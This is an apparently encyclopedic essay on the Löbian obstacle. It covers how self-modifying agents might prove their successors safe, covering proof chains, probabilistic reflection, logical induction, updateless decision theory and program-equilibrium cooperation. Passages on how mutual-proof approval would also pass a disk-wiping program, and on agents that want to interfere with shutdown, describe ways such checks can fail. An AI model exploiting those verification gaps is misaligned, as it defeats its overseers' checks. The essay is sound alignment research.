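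The argument for waiting depends on inferring "the button gets pressed" from "I will have found a proof that the button gets pressed". An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot make this inference, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A good repair has to remove the obstacle without bringing the paradox back.

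Suppose an agent waits only when its theory proves that someone will eventually press the button. If it waits and nobody ever does, the theory has proved a false claim that something will eventually happen. So an agent whose theory is sound for such claims cannot start an endless wait.

Herreshoff's chain fails the test, as can be seen by replacing the button press with the discovery of a contradiction in ZFC. Let φ(n) be the claim that some number from n upwards codes a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1. Tₙ can prove by cases that φ(n) is true if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(n + 1). If n codes such a proof, φ(n) is true. If it does not, ψ(n) holds, and Tₙ has the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. So if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(n + 1), then φ(n + 1) is true, and φ(n) follows. Finding the contradiction can therefore be deferred to the next theory at every step.

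Löb's theorem turns this into a proof. Let Q be the statement "for every n, Tₙ proves φ(n)", and suppose that PA proves Q. Then Tₙ₊₁ also proves Q, because it contains PA, and Tₙ can verify that Tₙ₊₁ proves Q. In the case where ψ(n) holds, Tₙ can conclude Q from the soundness schema. Q implies that Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(n + 1), so Tₙ derives φ(n) as before. All this reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves Q, then Q", and by Löb's theorem PA proves Q. Every theory in the chain therefore proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

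A flood barrier could be designed to close the inlets as soon as it finds a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the inlets stay open forever, but an agent that uses T₀ can prove that they will close. This false theorem does less harm when the goal is about every step, such as keeping the water below the rim. Because T₀ is consistent, an agent that uses it to prove that the water will always stay below the rim would still be right.

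A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because so many ways of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems and infinite situations seem so unlikely. A deadline removes the paradox, since the last agent before the deadline cannot leave pressing the button to a later agent. But a designer who relies on this has to make sure that every goal the agent adopts has a deadline.

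### How much trust a true chain allows

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* keeps Herreshoff's condition but requires less trust. Tₙ is PA plus the single axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". Every theory in the chain is consistent by the same argument as before, so all of these axioms are true. The theories are therefore sound, and the endless wait cannot occur.

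Tₙ needs only the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ to conclude that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves to hold at every step does hold. An agent that uses T₀ can therefore approve an offspring that uses T₁, and so on without end, if the goal is something like "the world is never destroyed" and a program could check it up to any given time. The chain doesn't help if the goal is that a button eventually gets pressed.

Each generation still loses a theorem, because T₀ proves the consistency of T₁ and T₁ does not. But the loss is limited when measured by a theory's *proof-theoretic ordinal*, which is roughly how long an ordering the theory can use for induction. This ordinal never rises along the chain, and since ordinals cannot keep falling forever, all the theories from some point on have the same one. Fallenstein conjectures that they all have PA's ordinal from the start.

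Fallenstein and Soares adapt the chain to agents that compare expected utilities. Suppose each future step has a utility between 0 and 1, and step t has weight ½ᵗ. Checking that a new policy does at least as well as the default means comparing two infinite sums, and no finite computation can add up all their terms. But the weights after step N add up to only ½ᴺ. So the new policy does at least as well exactly when, for every N and N′, its total up to step N, plus ½ᴺ, is at least the default's total up to step N′. If the utilities are computable fractions, a program can check this for any given N and N′. The comparison is then a claim about every step, which Fallenstein's chain covers.

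A true chain can allow more trust than this, up to a limit that logicians have located exactly. Łełyk and Walsh report that a program can list a chain of 1-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 1-consistent. Each theory is right about claims such as "after every alarm, the inlets eventually close", and proves that the next theory is right about them too. A stronger condition is *2-consistency*, which amounts to soundness for claims such as "from some point on, the program makes no more errors". Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that no program can list a chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent.

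The full soundness schema includes 2-consistency, so any computable chain in which each theory proves every instance of the schema for the next must contain unsound theories. The false theorems in Herreshoff's chain were therefore unavoidable. Łełyk and Walsh's own results concern chains that no program can list. Some of these reach 2-consistency and beyond if the theories are described in a suitable way, but an agent could not compute which theory to give its offspring.

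An agent in the 1-consistent chain can even leave pressing the button to its successors. The wait still ends, because the theories never prove a false claim that the button will be pressed. The proof that Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent may get longer as n grows, and at some step an agent must fail to find the proof it needs in the time it has, so it presses the button itself.

### Safety for κ steps

In Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present alongside Herreshoff's chain, all generations use the same theory. (The name comes from programming, where it describes code that works in the same way for every type of data.) The theory, Tκ, is PA with a new symbol κ for a natural number and an axiom for each formula φ:

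If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

No axiom fixes the value of κ. An agent performs an act only if Tκ proves that the act keeps the world safe for the next κ steps.

Suppose a parent wants to build an offspring that has the same rule and will take over one step from now. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ > 0, the parent knows that the offspring will have a Tκ-proof that its act keeps the world safe for κ steps from then on. By the axiom, the act actually keeps the world safe for κ − 1 steps. The parent also has to prove directly that the coming step is safe. The world is then safe for κ steps in total, as the parent's own rule requires, so the parent can build the offspring. The offspring can use the same argument to build its own successor, so the design tiles.

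The theory is also sound, whatever number κ stands for. The proof goes by induction.

1. If κ is 0, the new axioms have a false condition and are trivially true. So every theorem of Tκ is true when κ is 0.
2. Suppose every theorem is true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the new axioms state that if Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true. That is exactly what we have supposed, so the axioms are true, and every theorem is true when κ is n + 1.

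So if Tκ proves that an act keeps the world safe for κ steps, the act keeps it safe for every number of steps, and the builders can conclude that the world is safe forever.

The agent cannot draw this conclusion without the principle "if Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) for every n". When φ does not mention κ, this is the ordinary soundness schema, and adding it to the theory makes the theory inconsistent by Löb's theorem. The builders can see that κ is a placeholder, but the agent has to treat it as a definite number and cannot prove that this number is not 0. The agent can prove that its theory is consistent if κ > 0, but it cannot prove that its theory is consistent without that condition.

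In simple cases, such an agent does not disregard what happens after κ steps. It will not accept a bomb with a delay of a million steps, because it would have to prove that κ is less than a million, and it cannot do so when the theory is also sound for larger values. But its reasons differ from those of its builders, who want the world to stay safe at every step. The agent can justify its actions only up to step κ, and it cannot determine the value of κ.

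The procrastination paradox does not arise here. If the goal is that the button eventually gets pressed, the parent can prove only that if κ > 0, its offspring will ensure this. It cannot prove that κ > 0, so it cannot justify waiting. For the same reason, it cannot delegate goals of this kind.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's own proposal adds the predicate *assertible* to T. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect justification for asserting it, even if no fixed formal theory captures that justification. ■P means "P is assertible". The main axioms are as follows.

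- If P, then ■P.
- ■(P and Q) is equivalent to ■P and ■Q, and ■(P or Q) is equivalent to ■P or ■Q.
- ■(for every n, P(n)) is equivalent to "for every n, ■P(n)".
- If ■(P → Q) and ■P, then ■Q.
- The axioms of the theory are assertible.

Weaver's system has no axiom ■P → P, where ■P means that P is assertible. It also uses intuitionistic logic for sentences that contain ■, so one cannot assume that a sentence is either assertible or not.

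Both restrictions are necessary. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, L would be assertible by the first axiom, which contradicts what L states. So the theory proves that L is false. If the theory also had the axiom ■P → P, it could then prove that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L, and so reach a contradiction. Without that axiom, the argument stops before this point. But assuming that L is either assertible or not would still make a contradiction assertible.

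The enlarged theory proves that each of its own theorems is assertible. Its axioms are assertible, and each step in a proof leads from assertible lines to an assertible line, so by induction the last line is assertible. This result is close to a proof of the theory's own soundness, but Löb's theorem does not rule it out, because the conclusion is ■P (P is assertible) rather than P itself.

Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that whenever P permits an act, ■P permits it as well. This change resolves all four of M's puzzles. If M has proved "for every n, P(n) is provable", it can infer "for every n, ■P(n)" and then ■(for every n, P(n)), which permits the act. If M has proved "P or □P", it can infer ■P, because ■P follows from either one.

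Weaver proves that it is safe to act on ■P ("P is assertible") if T is sound, because the enlarged theory then proves no false sentence of arithmetic, and no such sentence with any number of ■s in front. It is not enough for T to be consistent. If T is PA + ¬Con(PA), the enlarged theory proves ■(0 = 1), and an agent that followed the new rule could take any action.

Delegation is harder, because the parent has to trust all the judgements its offspring will make. As with the boxes, a parent can approve an offspring whose rule has one ■ fewer than its own. To keep the count from running out, Weaver introduces symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. Agent i acts only if it can prove that the act leads to G with κᵢ copies of ■ in front. Every agent uses the same theory and can activate the next. A proof uses only finitely many of the new axioms, and ordinary numbers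 can satisfy any finite selection of them, so the axioms do not introduce a contradiction. But no ordinary numbers satisfy all of them, because the numbers would have to decrease forever.

Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He admits that this solution is nonstandard and thinks the problem, as posed, probably has no standard one. His safety theorem covers any ordinary number of ■s, but κ₁ is larger than every ordinary number, so the theorem does not show that G comes true when an agent acts on a proof of this kind. In the button example, each agent could activate the next, as its own rule permits, without any of them ever pressing the button.

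### A separate rule for rewriting code

An agent with separate rules for outward acts and for rewrites needs a T-proof that an act achieves G only when the act is outward. A rewrite only has to preserve both rules. By induction on the number of rewrites, every later version follows both rules, so every outward act has a T-proof that it achieves G. Builders who believe that T is sound can conclude that all these acts achieve G, and the agent never has to draw that conclusion. The agent could also replace its checker with one that accepts proofs in a different format, if it could prove that a program translates each such proof into a T-proof.

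Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected that there is no sharp line between an agent's code and the rest of the world. The rule for rewrites has another weakness: it does not mention G. An agent that is supposed to press the button may keep rewriting itself, or leave itself as it is, without ever proving that anyone will press it. It doesn't need the paradoxical argument to justify the delay. During a flood, a rewrite that takes an hour may do as much damage as a wrong command to the pumps. To rule out such rewrites, the agent would have to prove something about their effect on G, which would bring back the obstacle.

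### Trust up to a certain length

Real machines have limited memory, so it may be enough for an agent to trust proofs of at most n symbols. Checking one by one that none of these proofs ends in 0 = 1 would take time exponential in n. In 1986 Pavel Pudlák showed that theories such as PA and ZFC can prove that none does, with proofs whose length grows only polynomially with n.

The method relies on partial definitions of truth. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetic sentences, but for any given complexity, there is a formula that defines truth for sentences up to that complexity. A proof of at most n symbols contains no sentence longer than n symbols, so one such formula covers every sentence that could occur in it. With this formula, PA can prove that the axioms among those sentences are true and that the rules preserve truth, and conclude that the last line of every such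 proof is true. In particular, the last line is never 0 = 1. The same argument yields "if P has a proof of at most n symbols, then P".

A parent can therefore approve an offspring that uses the same theory but acts only on proofs of at most n symbols. The approval is itself a proof, so it must fit within the parent's own limit. If the approval takes n² symbols, a parent with a limit of a trillion can approve an offspring with a limit of a million. That offspring can approve one with a limit of a thousand, which can approve one with a limit of about thirty. A better method might slow the decline, but the proof needs at least nᶜ symbols for some constant c > 0, so its minimum length still grows with n.

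Self-improvement would normally produce a more capable successor that searches for longer proofs than its parent did. The parent can approve such a successor only if its own limit on proof length allowed an even longer proof from the beginning.

### Weakening the conditions of the theorem

Löb's proof uses the derivability conditions D1 to D3, so the theorem may not apply to a theory that lacks one of them. Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. They contain an axiom that no proof from these axioms, including this one, ends in 0 = 1. In PA such an axiom would produce a contradiction. Willard avoids this by using theories that can calculate with subtraction and division but do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Reasoning about proofs inside a theory involves numbers that grow quickly, and Willard's theories cannot prove that all the numbers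 Gödel's argument needs exist.

Some of these theories still prove, in translation, everything that PA proves about every step of a computation. But those that prove any two numbers have a sum can prove their own consistency only for a restricted style of proof, which does not use intermediate lemmas in the usual way. To cover ordinary proofs, Willard also had to give up the axiom that every number has a successor. An agent using such a theory cannot prove that there is always a next step, which is awkward if it must reason about all future steps.

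A proof of consistency also doesn't automatically let the agent trust safety claims. For that, a theory has to reason about reproducing a harmful run, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to Willard's theories because they are too weak for this sort of reasoning.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* takes a similar approach to knowledge and belief. It drops *positive introspection*, the counterpart of D3, by which an agent that knows or believes P also knows or believes that it does. The logic keeps the principles that whatever an agent knows is true, that the agent knows every theorem of the logic, and that it does not believe contradictions. It also requires that an agent believe P only if its beliefs do not rule out that it knows P. The paper describes this as more realistic for agents with incomplete information, which do not always know whether they know something.

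The repair fails for knowledge because the principles it keeps are already inconsistent. Let N be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know N".

1. Suppose the agent knows N. Whatever it knows is true, so N is true, and the agent does not know N. This is a contradiction, so the agent does not know N.
2. That conclusion is equivalent to N, so the logic proves N.
3. The agent knows every theorem of the logic, so it knows N, which contradicts step 1.

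No step in the argument uses introspection. The philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind in 1960. *Löb-Safe Logics* supports its claim of safety with small models in which Löb's theorem fails. Those models do not have to interpret sentences like N, even though the paper calls for a logic that allows such sentences.

The argument does not affect the logic's account of belief, because beliefs need not be true. But for the same reason, a parent cannot make the inference it needs, from "my offspring believes that this act achieves G" to "this act achieves G". Designers also cannot simply drop introspection (D3) for an agent that acts on formal proofs. Any theory with PA's arithmetic proves D3 for its own proofs, so they would have to give up some of the arithmetic, as Willard did.

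## Does trust have to take the form of proof?

An agent that acts on T-proofs already relies on T. When the parent A₁ opens a valve because T proves that this achieves G, it does not first prove that T's theorems are true. But in the parent-offspring model, A₁ must prove that T's theorems are true before it may rely on its offspring A₀, which also acts on T-proofs. If trusting an agent means proving that its reasoning is sound, then A₁ does not even trust itself. This suggests that the Löbian obstacle comes from a bad definition of trust.

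An agent can instead treat T's soundness as a belief about how T's sentences relate to the world, and hold that belief without stating it in T. The agent needs this belief to act on anything it proves. The belief is about T's proofs, whoever finds them, so A₁ can rely on A₀'s proofs for the same reason it relies on its own.

This works well if A₀ only looks for proofs. A₁ can check a proof it receives, or follow a rule that permits acting on □P, as Weaver's machine M could. A₀'s other beliefs don't matter as long as it delivers valid T-proofs. But in the model A₀ also acts, and A₁ has to decide beforehand whether to build A₀. Critics of the proposal ask what the extra belief changes in A₁'s program at that point.

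If the belief changes nothing, A₁ finds no T-proof that building A₀ achieves G, so it doesn't build A₀. If A₁ may use the belief as a premise, it in effect reasons in T+1, which is T plus its soundness schema. It can then approve an offspring that reasons in T, but not one that shares the extra belief and uses it to approve its own offspring. Widening the belief to "T together with this very belief is sound" makes the theory inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. The designers could instead let A₁ build any agent that follows A₁'s own rule, but that is the separate rule for rewriting code, which doesn't refer to G.

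An online debate between a proponent and a critic of this proposal ended without a design for an agent that uses it. The proponent said that whether A₀ would act well on its proofs was a separate problem, and promised a more formal treatment. The critic thought the whole point of trust was being able to delegate acts. The critic later conceded that insisting on a definition that forces the obstacle had been a mistake, but still did not understand how the proposal would work.

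The objection is right that an agent can rely on reasoning it has not proved sound, but the objection doesn't include a rule for when a program should do so. Most attempts to supply one replace proof with probability.

### A system that almost knows its own probabilities

By Tarski's theorem, T cannot define truth. In 2013 Paul Christiano had the idea of using probability instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász that a language can contain a symbol for its own probabilities.

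Let P(φ) be the probability that a system gives to the sentence φ. P is *coherent* if a total weight of 1 can be spread over possible worlds so that P(φ) is always the weight of the worlds where φ is true. Here the worlds all satisfy T's axioms, so every theorem of T has probability 1. The language has a symbol for P, so "P(φ) < ½" is also a sentence and has a probability.

The system can't know all its probabilities exactly, though that would be ideal. The *walkthrough of definability of truth*, a commentary on the paper, explains why. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were 1, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were less than 1, the system would be certain of that too, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.

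The paper's *reflection principle* asks for slightly less. For all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The fractions can be as close to P(φ) as one likes but cannot equal it, so the system can determine P(φ) to within any margin without having to determine it exactly.

Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) illustrates this with a sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%," which is equivalent to "P(W) < 0.3".

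- If P(W) were 0.2, the system would be certain that P(W) is less than 0.3. It would then be certain of W, so P(W) would be 1.
- If P(W) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(W) is more than 0.3. It would then be certain that W is false, so P(W) would be 0.
- The same goes for every other value except 0.3, so P(W) = 0.3.

Setting P(W) to 0.3 produces no contradiction. The system assigns probability 1 to P(W) being between 0.2999 and 0.3001. Within that range, it assigns 30% to P(W) being slightly under 0.3, which would make W true, and 70% to it being exactly 0.3 or slightly over. Anyone outside the system can see that W is false, because P(W) is exactly 0.3, which is not less than 0.3. The system can't reach this conclusion, because it never assigns probability 1 to the value being exactly 0.3.

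This is a mild restriction. A comment on the post compares it to programming, where careful programmers don't rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal. The larger gap in 2013 was that the proof used a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable P exists but not how to compute it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* also notes that nobody had yet shown how a self-modifying agent could use such a system to overcome the Löbian obstacle.

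Later work made this look less likely. The system's designers can prove that it satisfies the reflection principle, but the agent would have to believe the principle too in order to trust its own probabilities. The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that if a coherent P satisfies the principle, it assigns probability 0 to the claim that P is coherent and satisfies the principle. Some coherent systems assign probability 1 to this claim, but they do not satisfy the principle. The post came out of an attempt to have an agent start with a small positive probability for its own reflection principle and raise it by repeated updating, which cannot work if the probability starts at 0. A weaker version of the principle might still work.

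Some of the possible worlds behind these probabilities contain extra numbers beyond the ordinary ones. In the worlds where W is true, P(W) is less than 0.3 but more than 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on. The difference from 0.3 is smaller than 1/n for every ordinary number n, which is possible only in a world with extra numbers. Such worlds have at least 30% of the weight, and the post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that they have all of it for any coherent P that satisfies the principle. An agent that uses such a P might be certain that somebody will eventually press a button, although in its possible worlds this happens only at a step whose number is one of the extra ones, and that step never arrives.

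Such an agent can also make poor decisions. Another comment on Yudkowsky's post gives an example with a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 0.1". Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and option B pays $5. As with W, P(G) is exactly 0.1 and G is false, so A would pay $10. But if the agent is certain that it will choose B, the reflection principle doesn't limit what it believes would happen if it chose A. It may believe that G would then probably be true, which makes A look worth less than $5. So it chooses B, as it was certain it would.

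### Trust from a track record

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a method that a computer can carry out, at least in principle, and that treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and Pₙ(φ) is its price on day n. A slow theorem prover publishes T's theorems one after another. Traders buy and sell at the market's prices, using any strategy computable in polynomial time. The market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

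This condition forces the prices to follow patterns that T has not yet confirmed. Suppose a fast program writes out an endless list of sentences, one a day, and T eventually proves them all. If the market kept pricing them below, say, 90 cents, a trader could buy at that price, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and repeat. The prices must therefore approach $1, even if each proof arrives centuries after the sentence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan produced many formulas without proofs, and after Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

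A logical inductor also learns to trust T in this way, from experience and not from a proof. If T is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that T has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. The same holds for stronger theories, so a logical inductor that uses PA learns to trust ZFC's proofs up to these lengths.

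A program that assumed every theory consistent until someone found a contradiction would satisfy this too. A logical inductor does better. If a fast program lists infinitely many inconsistent theories, the inductor's prices come to reflect their inconsistency, even when the contradictions are far too long for anyone to have found. The probability of the full sentence Con(T) stays away from both 0 and 1, because T neither proves nor refutes it.

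An agent that hands decisions to its future self also needs to trust beliefs it doesn't yet have. Logical inductors do not expect their probabilities to rise or fall on average, but this is not enough for trust. An agent could give φ a probability of 50% today and be sure that tomorrow it will be certain of φ if φ is false and certain of not-φ if φ is true. Its expected probability for tomorrow would also be 50%, even though it has no trust in its future self.

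The natural counterpart of the soundness schema would be that if the agent learns that it will later give φ a probability above p, it should now give φ a probability of at least p. A sentence like W breaks this rule. Let χ be equivalent to "my later probability for χ is less than p". If the agent learns that its later probability for χ is above p, it should conclude that χ is false.

The theorem that logical inductors do satisfy uses a blurred threshold. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a list of sentences that a fast program can write out, and let m be a day after n that the agent can easily work out from n. Then

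Eₙ(True(φₙ) × High(φₙ)) ≳ p × Eₙ(High(φₙ)).

- Eₙ is the market's expected value on day n.
- True(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- High(φₙ) is 0 if the later probability Pₘ(φₙ) is p or less. Just above p it rises in a straight line, and it reaches 1 when the later probability is p + δ, for some small δ that the designers choose.
- The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to nothing as n grows.

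If p = 0.9 and φₙ is the sentence "controller n is safe", the theorem means roughly that, among the cases in which the agent expects to be more than 90% confident later, it already expects at least 90% of the controllers to be safe. Sentences like χ are no longer a problem, because a logical inductor's probabilities for them approach p, where High is close to 0, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0.

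Logical induction gives an agent something like the step Löb's theorem blocks, from "my later self will believe φ" to φ. But the agent never becomes certain of the step, which is guaranteed only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that the known bounds on how fast it learns are poor. Someone could replace its prices for the first billion days with nonsense and it would still be a logical inductor. Logical induction therefore gives no guarantee to a parent that has to decide today whether to build a particular offspring.

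Logical induction is also only a theory of belief, so it does not tell an agent which questions to think about or which act to choose. To compare acts, an agent has to consider what would happen if it did something that it will not do. The agent that took $5 when it could have had $10 made its mistake at this step, and it is unclear whether logical inductors have sensible beliefs about such cases.

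### Not wanting to change the other agent

*Understanding Trust* (March 2025), by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, defines trust in terms of decisions instead. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. The definition is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications, and the two agents may be the same agent at different times. It also covers trust between people and machines. An AI that trusts its operators in this sense does not want to interfere when they try to switch it off.

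Under this definition, the trusting agent only has to expect no gain from a change, and does not have to prove that the other's conclusions are true. But many agents do expect to gain by changing themselves, including most that follow standard theories of rational choice.

Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After heads, paying is just a loss, so an agent that considers only its present prospects refuses. If that agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would make itself an agent that pays.

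*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason to self-modify. The agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. UDT 1.0 chooses each act when the observation arrives, but evaluates it from that earlier standpoint. UDT 1.1 instead chooses a complete *policy* at once, with one act for every possible observation.

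The theorem for UDT 1.1 is that the agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. It relies on a *fairness* assumption, which is that a policy's value depends only on how the agent behaves. For example, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have. An observer would see no difference, so under the fairness assumption the two policies have the same value. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good counterpart without self-modification.

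Some assumption that the environment responds to agents' behaviour and not their code is unavoidable, because otherwise the environment could reward agents for changing themselves. The assumption excludes a world that punishes agents for being written in C++, for instance, but also some ordinary safety measures. If a verifier runs only those agents whose code it can analyse, it may run one agent and reject another that would behave identically, so the rejected agent has a reason to rewrite itself.

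Demski and the two co-authors find this first theorem unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision. This conflicts with the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button in each of two rounds. It knows which round it is in, but in the second it doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the chance of red in the other round is above two thirds, and that its present choice doesn't change that chance, red has the higher expected payoff. It may therefore press red both times, though it would have done better by modifying itself into an agent that presses green.

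The second theorem shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself if this kind of trap does not occur. The theorem rules the trap out by assuming *coordination*, which means that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's acts also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, as the paper concedes. The agent trusts itself because the assumption guarantees that it judges its own decisions favorably.

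In the third theorem, the agent reasons about how it will decide. Suppose it is now considering a modification that would force it to take some action *a* later. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. By fairness, the modification is worth as much as pretending to make it now and then doing a later anyway.
2. That is worth at most as much as the best possible combination of an act now, without self-modification, and an act later.
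3. The agent expects that a later act chosen as part of the best combination would achieve this value.
4. By a coordination assumption, UDT 1.0 would choose such an act later on its own.
5. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later. So some act without self-modification is worth at least as much as the modification.

The agent knows what rule it will follow later but not what it will do, as the Vingean principle requires. Step 3 is hard to satisfy, however, because the agent has to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what the choice would be. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The theorem also covers only modifications that change the response to a single observation and do not lead to further modifications, so it does not apply to an agent that wants to replace its whole method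 of reasoning.

All three theorems show that an agent will not *want* to remove a property. They do not show that the property is good, and they apply equally to agents with harmful and harmless goals. They are most useful to designers who have another reason to trust the first agent and want that reason to remain valid.

The proofs also assume that the agent's probabilities can refer to one another. Christiano's system would allow this but is not computable, and logical induction does not yet fit UDT, for two reasons. First, a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so it would be foolish to act on the commitments it would have made on the first day. Second, an updateless agent has to consider every belief state it might later be in, but a sentence that lists all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is much longer than any sentence to which it currently assigns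 a probability. Demski and co-authors describe a modification by Sam Eisenstat that deals with the second problem, and conjecture that further conditions would lead to a more realistic theorem.

### Would the obstacle come up in practice?

Some computer scientists doubt that any of this matters for real systems, because a self-modifying agent can limit itself to changes that ordinary program analysis can verify.

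Suppose the agent that runs a reservoir wants to replace its routine for choosing actions. It could divide the reservoir's possible states into a few hundred groups, by water level and valve settings, and draw an arrow from one group to another if the new routine could take any state in the first to any state in the second. The map may include transitions that never happen, but it includes every transition that could. If no path from the present state leads to an overflow, the new routine is safe, and a program can easily check this because the map is finite.

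This avoids Löb's theorem because the agent works out what the new routine does and never relies on what the routine has proved. But it works only if the agent can narrow down the routine's behaviour in advance. If the new routine acts on whatever proofs it finds, the agent cannot exclude any act without assuming that the proofs' conclusions are true. It then has to draw an arrow for every act, and some paths will lead to an overflow. The agent could still add a guard that blocks dangerous commands, if it can recognise them.

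Another suggestion is to accept any modification that comes with a proof of safety. Defenders of work on the obstacle reply that the tiling model starts from this rule. Rejecting many safe modifications for lack of a proof is tolerable, but under this rule an agent also rejects its own design.

Sceptics also point out that people predict their own behaviour fairly well without help from logic, and see no reason why AI should be different. An AI could, for instance, test a new version in simulation and adopt it if it does well. The defenders doubt that such methods are reliable enough for a system that changes itself billions of times. They know of no way except formal proof to reach the confidence each change would need.

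A system that can notice and undo a bad change needs far less confidence in each change. But this doesn't help when a change impairs the system's ability to notice bad changes, for example by introducing a mistake into the part that judges later ones. The sceptics' examples mostly concern changes to other parts, where ordinary verification works well.

The example of human reasoning also settles less than it seems to. People think their decisions will tend to be good because their beliefs are mostly accurate, and they don't fall into contradiction. But nobody has a complete formal theory of how an agent with limited computing power can reason this way about itself and act on the result. Logical induction gives part of that theory for beliefs, and the theorems about UDT, which rely on strong assumptions, give part of it for decisions.

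Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect the Löbian obstacle to block AI. If they are right, a self-improving system will approve its successors by some kind of reasoning that Löb's theorem does not block. The obstacle is still worth studying because the system's designers would need to know whether to trust that reasoning.

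## What happens when two agents each try to verify the other?

Suppose two companies want to connect their approval programs, A and B. Each program can read the other's source code and decides whether to accept the connection. A approves B exactly when it finds a T-proof that B approves A, and B follows the same rule.

Both programs find a proof and approve, even though A needs a proof about B, whose approval depends on a proof about A. Let a stand for "A approves B" and b for "B approves A".

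1. T proves □b → a and □a → b from the source code.
2. A proof of "a and b" yields a proof of each half. So T proves □(a and b) → (□a and □b).
3. Together these give □(a and b) → (a and b).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves "a and b".
5. So there are T-proofs of a and of b. The two searches find them, and both programs approve.

In the parent-offspring model, Löb's theorem prevents approval because the parent needs □P → P for sentences T does not prove. Here T proves □P → P for one sentence P, because the two rules make P true if it has a proof.

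The argument uses no facts about safety, so it would work just as well if A also contained code that wipes the disk. Each program correctly concludes that the other approves it, but the approvals are not evidence that either is safe.

Suppose instead that each program approves the other unless it finds a proof that the other condemns it. Let c stand for "A condemns B" and d for "B condemns A". T proves □d → c and □c → d, so by the same five steps each program condemns the other. This happens even if both are harmless, and even though the new rule seems more lenient than the old one.

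Because both rules refer to proofs, Löb's theorem leaves only the outcome the programs are trying to prove, which is that both approve. If A instead approved exactly when B approves, and B did the same, it would be consistent for both to approve or for both to refuse.

### Programs that read each other's code

These results come from work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets one more by defecting, whatever the other does, so under standard game theory, both are expected to defect.

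The prediction changes if the players are programs that read each other's source code first. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and nobody gains by replacing one of them with a program that defects, because the remaining CliqueBot would then defect too. But CliqueBot also defects against a copy with one extra comment in its code.

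*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. This is A's rule with "cooperate" in place of "approve", so two FairBots cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. The five steps don't require the two programs to have the same code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

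FairBots cooperate even when they use different theories, as long as both theories prove everything that some common theory such as PA proves, and the common theory can prove this. For example, a FairBot that uses PA + Con(PA) cooperates with one that uses PA + ¬Con(PA), although the two theories contradict each other.

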